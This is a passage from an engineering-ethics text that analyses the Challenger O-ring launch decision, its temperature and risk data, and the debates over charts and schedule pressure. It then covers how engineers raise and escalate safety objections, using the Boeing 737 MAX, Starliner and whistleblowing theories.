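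Kilminster's written rationale accepted that the O-rings would be 20°F colder than on the coldest earlier flight, that they would be harder and take longer to seal, and that more gas might pass the primary ring. The first of its two main grounds for launching was a test in which rings had sealed with cuts more than three times as deep as the erosion on that earlier flight. Boisjoly objected that the test did not address his concern, because he feared that the rings would not seal in time, however much rubber was left.

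The other reason was that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not, because gas would reach it before the metal parts moved. But the engineers worried that a cold primary ring might delay sealing until after the parts had moved. The managers also relied on tests in which gas at 30°F had not leaked past an O-ring. The test rig was a solid block of metal that did not open up as a real joint does, so the tests left out the movement that caused the danger.

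NASA accepted the new recommendation. When one of its managers asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. Mulloy called the shuttle programme's manager later that night about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the seals. He told the Rogers Commission that the issue should be handled at his level and that no launch rule had been broken. The programme manager, the launch director and NASA's head of space flight testified that they had not heard of Morton Thiokol's objections before the launch. The Commission concluded that failed seals in a joint of the right booster caused the accident the next morning.

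Lund later explained that he had always had to prove to NASA that his boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he and his colleagues tried instead to prove that the boosters would not work, and couldn't. He said he should have noticed the change. Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have met that standard. Five of the seals did not fail, so an engineer who claimed to have proved that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

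### What the flight record showed about temperature

The night before the launch, the argument about temperature turned largely on two damaged flights, one cold and one warm. The full record of 23 earlier flights with usable data on these joints was more informative. Seven had damaged O-rings, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Among these seven, damage looks only loosely related to temperature, because it occurred on both cool and warm days.

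Someone who looks only at the flights with O-ring damage can't see how often a shuttle flew at each temperature without damage. All 16 undamaged flights launched at 66°F or above.

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66 to 81°F | 19 | 3 |

If seven of the 23 flights had been damaged at random, regardless of temperature, the chance that the four coldest would all be among them would be about 1 in 250. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between "cold" and "warm" was chosen after looking at the results, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. The University of Waterloo uses the case to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

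Its example comes from a 1989 paper by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, who used only data from before the accident. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no result to a measurement:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × temperature

Here p is the probability of damage, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the flight data. If b is negative, each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by the same factor. The fit uses every flight, including those that came back undamaged. The statisticians found strong evidence that cold increased damage.

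Damage to one ring does not usually destroy a shuttle, so they also had to estimate how often damage would lead to the failure of a whole joint. For a launch at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger took off, they estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure to be at least 13%. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%. With seven people aboard, expected deaths would have fallen from at least 0.91 to about 0.14.

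The 13% estimate is much less certain than it looks. The coldest flight in the data was at 53°F, so the estimate extrapolates 22 degrees below that, and real seals might fail suddenly below some temperature or hold up better than the curve implies. The statisticians gave a range of possible values with a median of 13% and an average of 16%, which is higher because the true risk could have been far above 13%. Unlike the engineers, the statisticians also knew that the seals would cause an accident, which made it much easier to choose the right question.

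Even the 2% risk, or one loss in 50 flights, would have been very high for a programme that was about to carry a schoolteacher into space. Delaying the launch would have removed most of the extra danger from cold, but the seals would still have needed a new design.

### The dispute over the engineers' charts

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In his view, the engineers had the right theory, that cold damaged the seals, but did not show the evidence for it. None of the 13 charts he counted plotted damage against temperature, and they left out the temperatures of 92% of the flights. By concentrating on blow-by, the engineers also made the October 1985 flight look like a counterexample to the theory, although it had much less damage overall than the January flight. Tufte drew a scatterplot of damage against temperature for every flight and claimed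 that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

Boisjoly and three co-authors, led by the philosopher Wade Robison, replied in 2002. They made three objections:

- The engineers did not have the launch temperatures for all the flights, although they had tried to get them.
- Tufte measured the wrong thing. His scale combined erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all.
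- His chart mixed the temperatures of O-rings with those of the surrounding air. In January 1985 the air had warmed to 64°F by launch while the rings were still at 53°F.

The engineers could not plot numbers they did not have, so the first objection is a good defence against the charge that they were incompetent. But it does little to excuse Morton Thiokol and NASA, which had a year after the January 1985 flight to estimate the ring temperatures. Anyone could have done this in a few days from the weather recorded at every launch. A National Academies committee that later reviewed NASA's methods used the O-rings to demonstrate how to analyse such a trend.

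The second objection only partly succeeds. A measure of blow-by would have been closer to the engineers' theory, but a rough measure that includes all the flights can still reveal a pattern that a precise comparison of two flights can't. Tufte is least convincing when he claims that a graph would have stopped the launch. Kilminster had already accepted in his rationale that cold would slow the seals. The managers approved the launch because they thought enough margin remained and because nobody had proved otherwise. A scatterplot whose coldest flight was at 53°F would not have settled what would happen at 29°F.

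### How likely engineers and managers thought a failure was

NASA had no agreed figure for the risk of losing a shuttle, and some of its officials distrusted such figures. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability at the agency, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything". In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by managers. He observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

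Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The table only roughly supports Feynman's contrast. Rocketdyne's engineers were 33 times more optimistic than Marshall's, so being an engineer did not guarantee a cautious estimate. Most of these figures were also professional opinions without a published calculation.

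The boosters could be compared with earlier solid-fuel rockets. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of such rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether NASA meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

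The shuttle's 24 safe flights could not settle the disagreement, because even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, there was about a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

The damaged seals were better evidence of the risk. Managers cited a "safety factor of three" because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed. Feynman answered by comparing the O-ring to a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not mean it to crack at all. Nobody understood why some rings eroded more than others, so nobody could rule out that the next one would erode three times as much.

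### Whether schedule pressure caused the launch

The Rogers Commission concluded that Morton Thiokol reversed its recommendation at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly likewise blames intimidation by the customer. He says NASA spent a long time questioning the advice to wait but accepted the advice to launch without asking one probing question. On this reading, the managers put a contract and a schedule ahead of safety.

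Vaughan, who proposed the normalization of deviance, rejects the usual "schedule-over-safety" story. Lynch and Kline (2000) describe her argument in *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* and agree that this story is mistaken. She argues that the managers were following the rules as they understood them and did not knowingly accept a dangerous launch. After several years of precedents, she says, erosion counted as an acceptable risk under those rules.

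Much of the testimony supports Vaughan. Mulloy defended the launch with a rationale that NASA had documented in 1982, long before anyone was worried about this launch date. NASA did not log O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so its tracking system never brought the problem to senior officials. Hardy would not have launched against the contractor's advice, which suggests that he was not determined to launch whatever the risk. Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. But he and the other managers were explaining themselves after seven deaths, and had strong reasons to present their decision as a sincere technical judgement.

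Vaughan's theory does less to explain the change of standard that Lund described. Precedent can explain why the managers thought the seals were safe enough, but NASA's precedent was to require contractors to prove that a flight was safe. Mulloy called the evidence inconclusive, and Boisjoly points out that under that rule, inconclusive evidence should have stopped the launch.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. Vaughan accepts, as Lynch and Kline note, that pressure to keep flying helped shape what people at NASA considered normal. Pressure can make people ask for more proof before a delay than before a launch, without anyone consciously trading lives for time. This explanation best fits what happened on the night, although nobody can show that a looser schedule would have changed the managers' decision.

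An engineer in the room would draw different lessons from the two accounts. If the Commission is right, she should notice when a customer's displeasure has changed the question, and insist on returning to the original one. Lund was best placed to do this because he was a vice-president, he had already given his recommendation, and NASA had said it would not launch against the company's advice.

If Vaughan is right, the best time to object was a year earlier, when a review board decided that blow-by on the coldest flight was acceptable. Boisjoly took his main chart for the conference call unchanged from a briefing in August 1985, and he told the Commission that it set out the reasons for continuing to fly. He and his colleagues had helped create the precedent they were now trying to overturn. Lynch and Kline therefore want engineers to learn to question routine decisions rather than prepare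 mainly for a confrontation with management. They also think Vaughan is too pessimistic about whether engineers can change such practices themselves.

### Judging the decision apart from its outcome

According to TU Delft's teaching text, the explosion does not prove that the managers decided badly, because no space flight is completely safe and a justifiable risk can still end in disaster. If NASA had waited for 60°F and lost the shuttle to the 2% risk, waiting would still have been a better decision than launching.

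A bad decision can also turn out well, and the managers' reasoning would have been just as poor if Challenger had survived. If the 13% estimate is right, the shuttle had about an 87% chance of not being destroyed by a seal failure. Boisjoly and his colleague Bob Ebeling had expected a leaking booster to explode at ignition, and when they saw the shuttle clear the tower, Ebeling whispered that they had "dodged a bullet." Boisjoly had told Thompson that morning that he hoped for a safe flight, and also for seals burned nearly all the way through, so that someone with authority would finally stop the launches.

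The managers made a bad decision given what they knew before the launch. They approved a launch with the seals 24 degrees colder than on any previous flight, even though the coldest of those flights had shown signs of trouble with the seals. The caucus produced no new data about sealing in the cold. Neither the crew nor the officials who made the final decision knew about the dispute. A delay would have cost money, but the launch could have been rescheduled.

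Hindsight also affects the evidence. The launch director and the director of Marshall told the Commission that they would have opposed the launch if they had known more. They may have been right, but they said this after hearing days of testimony about why the seals failed. The Commission's view that a launch would have been "highly unlikely" if the decision-makers had known all the facts depends partly on such statements.

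An outcome can still be good evidence about whether a risk estimate was accurate. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is about 0.025% at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight, and about 22% at the 1 in 100 that Feynman reported from engineers. The accident therefore made the managers' figure almost impossible to believe, although it did not prove the engineers right.

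### What an engineer can say without proof

Boisjoly could not prove that the seals would fail, and it would have been a mistake to claim that they would. Goldberg, the law professor who wrote about separatism, imagines him calling journalists at midnight to warn that the seals would fail and cause a disaster. According to the later estimate, that prediction would most likely have been wrong. An engineer who overstates her case also makes it easier for her opponents to attack.

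She can make a strong case from what is known and what is missing. The engineers could have put the following to NASA that night without any new data:

- The coldest O-rings on any flight were at 53°F, and the coldest in a full-scale test firing were at 47°F. Tomorrow's will be at about 29°F.
- The coldest flight had the worst blow-by in these joints, and our bench test found that cold slows the rings.
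- We have no test of a real joint at 29°F, so we cannot tell you that it will seal.
- If we wait and we are wrong, NASA loses some time. If we launch and we are wrong, the crew may die.

Most of this information was spread across the engineers' 14 charts, but the charts ended by recommending a minimum launch temperature of 53°F, which shifted the argument away from whether to launch at 29°F. NASA's managers could fairly dispute that limit, but they would have found it harder to explain why they were confident about launching at 29°F.

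She also doesn't need to be sure her theory is right. Suppose she thinks there is only a one in four chance that cold matters, and that if it does, it raises the risk of disaster from 2% to 13%. Launching in the cold then adds ¼ × 11, or 2.75, percentage points to the risk, which more than doubles it. Even a manager who thinks she is probably wrong about the cold could accept this calculation and decide to wait.

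In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly thinks engineers should sign off on a product only if they would let their own wife or children use it without any reservations, a test he learned from a quality manager. No honest engineer could have said yes for any shuttle flight, so the test would have ended the programme if applied as a general rule. It works better as a way to compare one launch with another. An engineer who would accept the ordinary risks of a shuttle for her family, but would want them to wait for a warmer day, has a reason to delay this launch without opposing every other one.

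## Getting a safety objection heard inside the organisation

The engineers at Morton Thiokol reached the right people in time but were still overruled, partly because their charts ended with a temperature limit that NASA could dispute. Good wording can make an objection harder to dismiss, but an engineer also needs to get it to someone other than the manager whose deadline it threatens.

### Writing an objection that someone can act on

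Managers find it easier to choose the ethical course when the risks are "both specific and well documented", as Hoke puts it in discussing the lessons that Allan McDonald drew from Challenger. An objection is specific enough to act on if it covers:

- the limit that the project is about to exceed, or the check it is about to skip
- the evidence, and how uncertain it is
- what would change the engineer's mind
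- the decision she wants, who should make it and by when.

Suppose the footbridge engineer writes this to her project manager:

> I'm not comfortable with the rod test. We cut it short, and I think we should look at it again before we open.

He can agree with all of it, promise to look at the test and open the bridge on time. A stronger version would be:

> The council's limit is 0.002 deaths a year. To show that the bridge meets it, we planned to load a rod two million times, but we stopped at 500,000. Welds of this type that crack usually do so at around a million cycles, so our test could not have detected the failure we most expect. I don't know whether our rods will crack, but if they do, I estimate the risk at ten times the limit. The laboratory needs 30 more days, and if the rod survives, I will withdraw this objection. Please ask the council to decide by Friday whether to postpone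 the opening, or to open for one year only while the laboratory finishes. I will not sign the certificate before then.

The manager can still refuse, but he now has to refuse a specific request. By naming in advance the result that would satisfy her, the engineer commits herself to accepting it, shows that she isn't against the bridge, and tells the manager what information is worth paying for.

Managers should listen to safety objections even when they are incomplete. An engineer who lacks the evidence can ask for a smaller decision first, as NASA's engineers did when they requested pictures of Columbia's wing.

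### Stop-work authority

Some employers let any worker stop a job that looks dangerous without first asking a supervisor. US federal rules require offshore oil and gas operators to give this authority to everyone on site, including contractors. A worker who sees an imminent danger tells the people doing the job, and they stop. Work resumes only when a person the operator has named in advance decides it is safe, so anyone who wants to restart has to show that it is.

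The main cost of stopping work over a safety objection is lost production. Many stops will turn out to have been unnecessary, but stopping can still be worthwhile. Suppose each stop costs £5,000 and one in 200 prevents a death, valued at £2m, while the rest prevent nothing. The average benefit is then £10,000 a stop, twice the cost.

Stop-work authority doesn't help workers who don't recognise the danger. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority in 2010, but they misread a pressure test as showing that the well was sealed, and the blowout that followed killed 11 people. The authority also becomes a formality if workers have seen a colleague punished for using it. If nobody on a busy site has stopped a job for years, the manager should find out why before taking it as a good sign.

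The authority works best for dangers that are close and visible, such as a missing guard on a machine. A shortened test looks harmless to the person running it, and the rod may not fail for years. Engineers need another route for objections to designs and evidence.

### Independent technical authority

After the loss of Columbia, the accident board recommended that NASA give an independent body control over technical requirements and waivers to them. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, funded separately from the projects they oversee. When a project wants to accept a remaining safety risk, the relevant authority must agree that the risk is acceptable. If the risk is to people, they or someone who speaks for them must also consent, which the Challenger crew had no chance to do for the risk from the seals.

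The organisation has to pay for a second set of experts and wait for their decisions. These experts depend on the project team for much of their information. They may miss problems if they stay outside the team's daily work, but after years of taking part in it they may start to share the team's hopes for the launch date. Their consent has become a formality if they never refuse anything, or if managers routinely find someone else to approve what they refused.

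### NASA's dissenting-opinion procedure

Under NASA's rules for managing projects, NPR 7120.5, a team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or dissent formally. The dissent needs a sound rationale and must be important enough for senior managers to review. The procedure has four steps:

1. The two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends.
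2. They send this to the next level of management, on both the project side and the technical-authority side, and notify the level above that.
3. The managers record their decision, give it to the dissenter and keep it with the project's records.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal to higher levels, as far as NASA's Administrator.

In an emergency, the two sides can present the dispute orally and write it up afterwards.

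The second step takes the objection above the project manager. If a NASA engineer on the Challenger call had been able to file a formal dissent, Lawrence Mulloy could not have kept the dispute from reaching his superiors.

The joint document makes managers' work easier by showing them what the two sides dispute. But it takes time, and the dissenter has to write it with the person who overruled her. She also has to sign a permanent record that people who influence her career will read. The procedure becomes a formality if managers file the document and carry on without answering it. Managers can also misuse the procedure by treating the absence of a formal dissent as proof that everyone agreed.

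Barkett and colleagues recommend that organisations document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure. They base this on case studies and have not tested it. A written answer at least forces a manager to give reasons that others can check.

### How objections failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing employees raised concerns about the 737 MAX for years before two crashes killed 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces what happened to those concerns. It draws on about 600,000 pages of records and on interviews with senior managers.

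Boeing launched the MAX under intense pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo. Managers put clocks in their main conference room to count down to milestones such as the first flight. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the programme, called them "an excitement generator", but said the team had a mantra about "the value of a day". Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, a goal that shaped the design more directly.

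That goal counted against a proposal for synthetic airspeed, a system that estimates an aircraft's speed from other data if the usual sensors fail. Boeing's 787 already had it. In 2013 a technical pilot warned that making it standard on the MAX would probably jeopardise the training goal. A year later, an internal document recommended it as one of eight changes to prevent accidents in which pilots lose control. In a complaint reported by the Seattle Times, an engineer said that managers had heard the proposal three times and rejected it over cost and training. Leverkuhn told investigators that he first learned of it from the press.

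Synthetic airspeed might not have prevented either crash. Losing the speed estimate could have given the crew of the Lion Air flight in October 2018 a clue that a sensor had failed. The crew of the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 diagnosed the problem correctly and still crashed.

Other warnings concerned MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down in both crashes. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot found that responding too slowly to an unwanted activation could be "catastrophic". In June 2016 engineers asked what faulty sensor data would do and whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. On the Lion Air flight, the software activated more than 20 times. Boeing did not give the 2012 result to the FAA, airlines or pilots because it believed the regulations did not require it to. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) adds that Boeing told regulators the software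 had worked well on a military tanker, although the MAX version differed in important ways.

The engineers asked the right questions, but their colleagues could answer with an assumption about how pilots would behave. If the engineers had asked to withhold approval until ordinary pilots had faced repeated activations in a simulator, their colleagues would have found it harder to close the request without new evidence.

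### A factory manager's request to stop production

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the 737 MAX, emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme. He asked Campbell to shut down the line temporarily so that workers could safely finish the 38 incomplete aircraft standing outside. Pierson wrote that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading people to bypass established processes.

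| Date | Whom Pierson told | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2018 | Campbell, by email | Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule |
| 18 July 2018 | Campbell, in person | Campbell said he was already taking action, but production did not slow |
| 19 December 2018, after the first crash | Boeing's chief executive | A company lawyer contacted him on 7 January |
| 19 February 2019 | Every member of Boeing's board | No reply before the second crash on 10 March |
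| 12 March 2019 | The board again | No reply |

Pierson, a retired naval officer, recalls telling Campbell that the military would stop work in such conditions, and Campbell answering that the military was not a profit-making organisation. At its peak, the factory built 52 aircraft a month, and Boeing made an estimated $12m to $15m on each. Stopping for a month would have held up $624m to $780m of profit, much of which Boeing would have received later as long as airlines kept their orders.

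Boeing's chief executive told Congress that the company had added quality checks and given Pierson information about his concerns. Pierson denies receiving that information. Boeing did not slow the production line until April 2019. It stopped the line in January 2020, when it had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage and didn't know when the MAX would fly again.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production problems contributed to either crash. If Boeing had stopped the line when Pierson asked, MCAS would have had the same faults. His request was still reasonable, because exhausted workers who skip steps can build dangerous defects into any aircraft.

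### Undue pressure and delegated certification

Boeing also had employees who did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. These "authorized representatives" are paid by Boeing but are supposed to put the FAA's interests first. Delegation gives the FAA expertise it lacks, but it means that some of the people checking an aircraft work for the company that wants it approved.

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed more than 520 people involved in this work. Of the authorized representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those reported experiencing it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, schedules and confusion from serving both Boeing and the FAA.

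The survey doesn't show how many gave in, or whether anyone approved something unsafe as a result. Boeing's chief executive pointed out that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. That reflects well on Boeing's training, but it also means ignorance of the procedure can't explain the problem. In an internal complaint about the MAX, an engineer said that fear of retaliation was high "despite all official assurances".

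Engineers could not always rely on an appeal to the FAA. Barkett and colleagues note that congressional investigators found FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about certification.

Boeing later changed how it managed its representatives. In February 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA found that this had left fewer opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs, so the representatives were not fully independent of the people whose work they checked.

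### Starliner and the decision to return without a crew

Boeing also built Starliner, a capsule that took two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024. The test flight should have lasted eight to 14 days. As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters shut down and the spacecraft temporarily lost full control of its movement. Troubleshooting recovered four of the five, and the capsule docked.

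NASA and Boeing then disagreed about whether the astronauts should return in the Starliner capsule. After more tests on the ground, NASA brought it back empty that September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. During Starliner's descent, another thruster failed, leaving that system unable to tolerate a further failure. The capsule landed safely, so a crew would probably have survived, but NASA was still right not to risk the astronauts' lives in a spacecraft whose faults nobody fully understood. It was still looking for the technical root cause 18 months later (NASA, 2026).

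People who objected to using Starliner had advantages that Pierson lacked. The customer could overrule the manufacturer, and a different company could bring the astronauts home. A manager who doubted the capsule could therefore decide against using it without leaving them stranded.

NASA reached a safe decision, but its investigation report, released in February 2026, found that staff perceived leaders at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which oversees private crew flights, as "dismissive of dissenting views". SpaceQ (2026), which reproduces the main findings, also lists unclear decision-making authority and years of stress from constantly being close to a launch. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, blamed more than 30 launch attempts for "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Michigan Public (2026). Roulette reports that some meetings about the crew's return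 turned into yelling matches.

These findings rest partly on what people remembered and how they saw their leaders, and some may have felt ignored because they lost the argument. But Isaacman accepted that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. That wish was reasonable, since having a second company let NASA bring the crew home, but it also gave people a respectable reason to keep defending Starliner.

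NASA could have moved responsibility for the investigation to its safety office by declaring a mishap or close call soon after Starliner docked. It didn't, and *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that NASA's safety advisers concluded this prolonged the confusion over who owned the risk. NASA did not classify the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until 2026. Managers had similarly kept foam loss off the agenda before Columbia's last flight by giving it a lesser classification.

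An earlier review of culture looked mainly at the contractor, Boeing. After a faulty uncrewed test of Starliner, NASA planned to interview staff across the company about safety before any astronauts flew. The 2026 report on the crewed test flight also found problems in NASA's own programme. Boeing said it had made "significant cultural changes" since that flight, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

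### Why employees stay silent and what helps them speak

Employees often keep a concern to themselves even when they think it matters. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Interviewees feared that they would be seen as troublemakers, that they would damage relationships, or that nothing would change. The sample was small, and the 85% may include people who felt this way only once, so an employer can't use the figure to estimate how many concerns it is missing.

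A manager's behaviour seems to affect whether employees speak up. James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain for *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007). Employees spoke up more when they thought their managers were open to suggestions, partly because they felt safer doing so. A survey can't fully separate cause from effect, since managers may also become more open towards employees who bring them useful ideas.

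Managers can mistake openness for poor performance. Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared hospital nursing teams and found more detected drug errors in those with better leadership, probably because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. A manager who rewards teams for raising few objections may therefore be rewarding them for keeping quiet about risks.

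Experiments give clearer evidence that support from peers helps. In Stanley Milgram's *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965), an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. Without support, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum, compared with four of 40 when two people posing as fellow participants refused to go on. The participants weren't risking their jobs, so the effect may be smaller at work.

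An engineer can use this finding by asking colleagues who share her concern to say so at the same meeting. This won't always be enough. Roger Boisjoly and a colleague both argued against launching Challenger, but NASA launched it anyway.

Managers can reduce the courage it takes to support an objection by asking each specialist for a view before giving their own. Kroll and colleagues go further and suggest rewarding "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what is wrong. They report no test of the idea, and colleagues may start to ignore a permanent critic. A company could avoid that by giving the role to a different engineer at each review and requiring the project manager to answer that engineer in writing.

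## What to do after being overruled

Suppose the footbridge manager reads the engineer's objection, rejects it and confirms the opening date. The engineer can still record her dissent, refuse to sign, appeal to someone more senior, report to a regulator, go public or resign. The later steps usually have worse consequences for her, and a public accusation does the most damage if she is wrong. She can also combine steps, for example by refusing to sign while she appeals.

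### Staying inside the organisation

Recording the dissent is the easiest option. A dated note of the evidence and the manager's answer prevents anyone from later claiming that nobody objected, and it helps the next engineer who has the same worry. But the bridge will still open unchanged, so the note may protect the engineer who wrote it more than it protects the drivers.

A note can be enough when an engineer has only a suspicion. In one NSPE case, a police car broke through the wall of a bridge and the officer died. An engineer inspecting the pavement noticed what looked like an older defect in the wall. He told his client, who told the public agency in charge. At their request, he kept the observation in his notes but left it out of his final report. NSPE's ethics board approved, because he had only looked at the wall and apparently had no expertise in structures. He still had to check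 that the agency followed up. The footbridge engineer has stronger grounds, since she knows how this type of weld fails and where the test stopped.

An engineer who refuses to sign withholds something the manager needs, but her refusal achieves little if the law doesn't require her signature or another engineer will sign. She should therefore send her written reasons to anyone the manager asks to sign instead, so that person can't say they didn't know. The manager may also take her off the project, and she would lose access to the test results.

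An engineer can appeal to senior executives or the board, who may care less about the opening day and more about what a collapse would do to the company. An appeal also lets the company correct the problem without a scandal. But directors depend on managers for most of their information, and they may not answer in time. Boeing's board had not replied to Ed Pierson when the second 737 MAX crashed. The engineer should say when she needs an answer and treat silence after that date as a refusal.

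### Going outside

A regulator may be able to demand the laboratory's records and close the bridge. It can also check her claim before the public hears it, so a mistaken report to a regulator does less harm than a mistaken news story. But she has to disclose her employer's confidential information, and the regulator may be slow or lack the power to act.

Going public lets drivers take another road, which a private inquiry does not. A public warning is also hard to undo. Journalists can't inspect the rods, and readers may remember an "unsafe bridge" long after the laboratory has found nothing wrong. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) distinguishes between reports made inside an organisation, to supervisory authorities and to the media, and holds that reports to the media raise the most ethical questions.

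Legal protection often depends on whom an engineer tells, so she should get advice before she tells anyone outside her organization. In Britain, the Engineering Council's *Guidance on Whistleblowing for engineers and technicians* (2025) explains where to find that advice.

### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test for going public. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if:

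1. the product will do serious and considerable harm
2. they have told their superiors
3. their immediate superiors have not dealt with the concern, and they have then tried every channel in the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public only if two further conditions hold:

4. they have documented evidence "that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company is wrong
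5. they have strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

The stricter conditions for a duty reflect the harm whistleblowing can do. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* notes that whistleblowers often make huge personal sacrifices, and that unjustified whistleblowing may harm the organisation. It would be unreasonable to demand those sacrifices when the engineer has only a hunch, or when nobody will act on the report.

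The footbridge engineer has strong but incomplete evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a one in four chance that the rods will crack. The expected number of deaths is then ¼ × 0.02 + ¾ × 0.001 = 0.00575 a year, nearly three times the council's limit.

Her case doesn't literally meet the first condition, because she can't say that the bridge *will* do harm. But a literal reading would rule out warnings about almost any risk, so it makes more sense to ask whether the risk is serious. She has met the second condition. The third is a problem if the directors next meet after the opening, but an urgent letter with a deadline should satisfy it. She may therefore go public.

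Whether she must do so depends on what she claims. She meets the fourth condition if she claims that nobody has shown that the bridge meets the council's limit, and that the company was wrong to record the test as "passed", because her evidence would convince an impartial observer of both points. It would not convince that observer that the rods will crack.

The fifth is harder, because she can't know how an authority will respond until she contacts it. On a reasonable reading, she would have to report to a body that can close the bridge, because doing so has a realistic chance of preventing the harm. She would not yet have a duty to call a newspaper.

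De George's fourth condition has a serious weakness when a deadline has cut testing short. The engineer lacks proof because the manager cancelled the other 1.5 million cycles. If incomplete evidence excused her, a company could remove its engineers' duty to report by stopping tests before a problem appeared.

### Davis's complicity theory

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that theories like De George's don't fit what we know about whistleblowers. Ethics Sage's *When should you blow the whistle* explains that these theories usually start from a duty to prevent serious harm to others when we can do so with little sacrifice, but Davis points out that whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. *Whistle-blowing and morality* similarly criticizes engineering textbooks that call whistleblowing mandatory, and cites the political scientist C. Fred Alford's claim that most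 whistleblowers who are fired lose their homes.

Davis also observes that whistleblowers often fail to prevent the harm, and that some speak up after it has already happened. Roger Boisjoly testified about the Challenger launch after the crew had died, but most people would still think it wrong if he had helped his company give a misleading account.

Davis bases the duty on complicity instead. On his theory, an engineer must reveal what she knows if:

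- she learned it through her work for an organisation that she joined voluntarily
- she believes, correctly and with good reason, that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong
- she believes, correctly and with good reason, that her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks.

This gives a clearer answer on the footbridge. The company is telling the city that the rods passed a test they never completed, which is misleading whether or not the rods crack. The engineer's work makes that report more credible, so she has to correct it even if she has no evidence that anyone will listen.

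The theory has its own gaps. Under it, an engineer in another department who happened to see the test records would have no duty to warn anyone, although his warning could save just as many lives. It also focuses on the engineer's part in the wrong, while the drivers care most about whether the bridge falls. Defenders of the older theory add that Davis misread both that theory and the Challenger case.

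Honest mistakes are a further problem. If Diane Vaughan is right that Morton Thiokol's managers sincerely thought the seals were safe enough, they made a bad judgement but may not have done serious moral wrong. Davis's theory would then give Boisjoly a duty to testify afterwards, but perhaps no duty to go outside the company the night before the launch, when a warning might still have saved the crew. De George's theory at least focuses on the danger, but it requires engineers to exhaust every internal channel first, which Boisjoly could hardly have done in one evening. Either theory can miss a duty that the other would recognise, so an engineer whose case fails one theory's test should not treat that as permission to stay silent.

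A third view is that reporting is part of how an organisation normally corrects itself. Jing, in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, attributes this view to the philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola, and objects that it assumes an open organisation that works well. An engineer whose company has just dismissed her objection may have reason to doubt that she works for one.

### What happens to people who report

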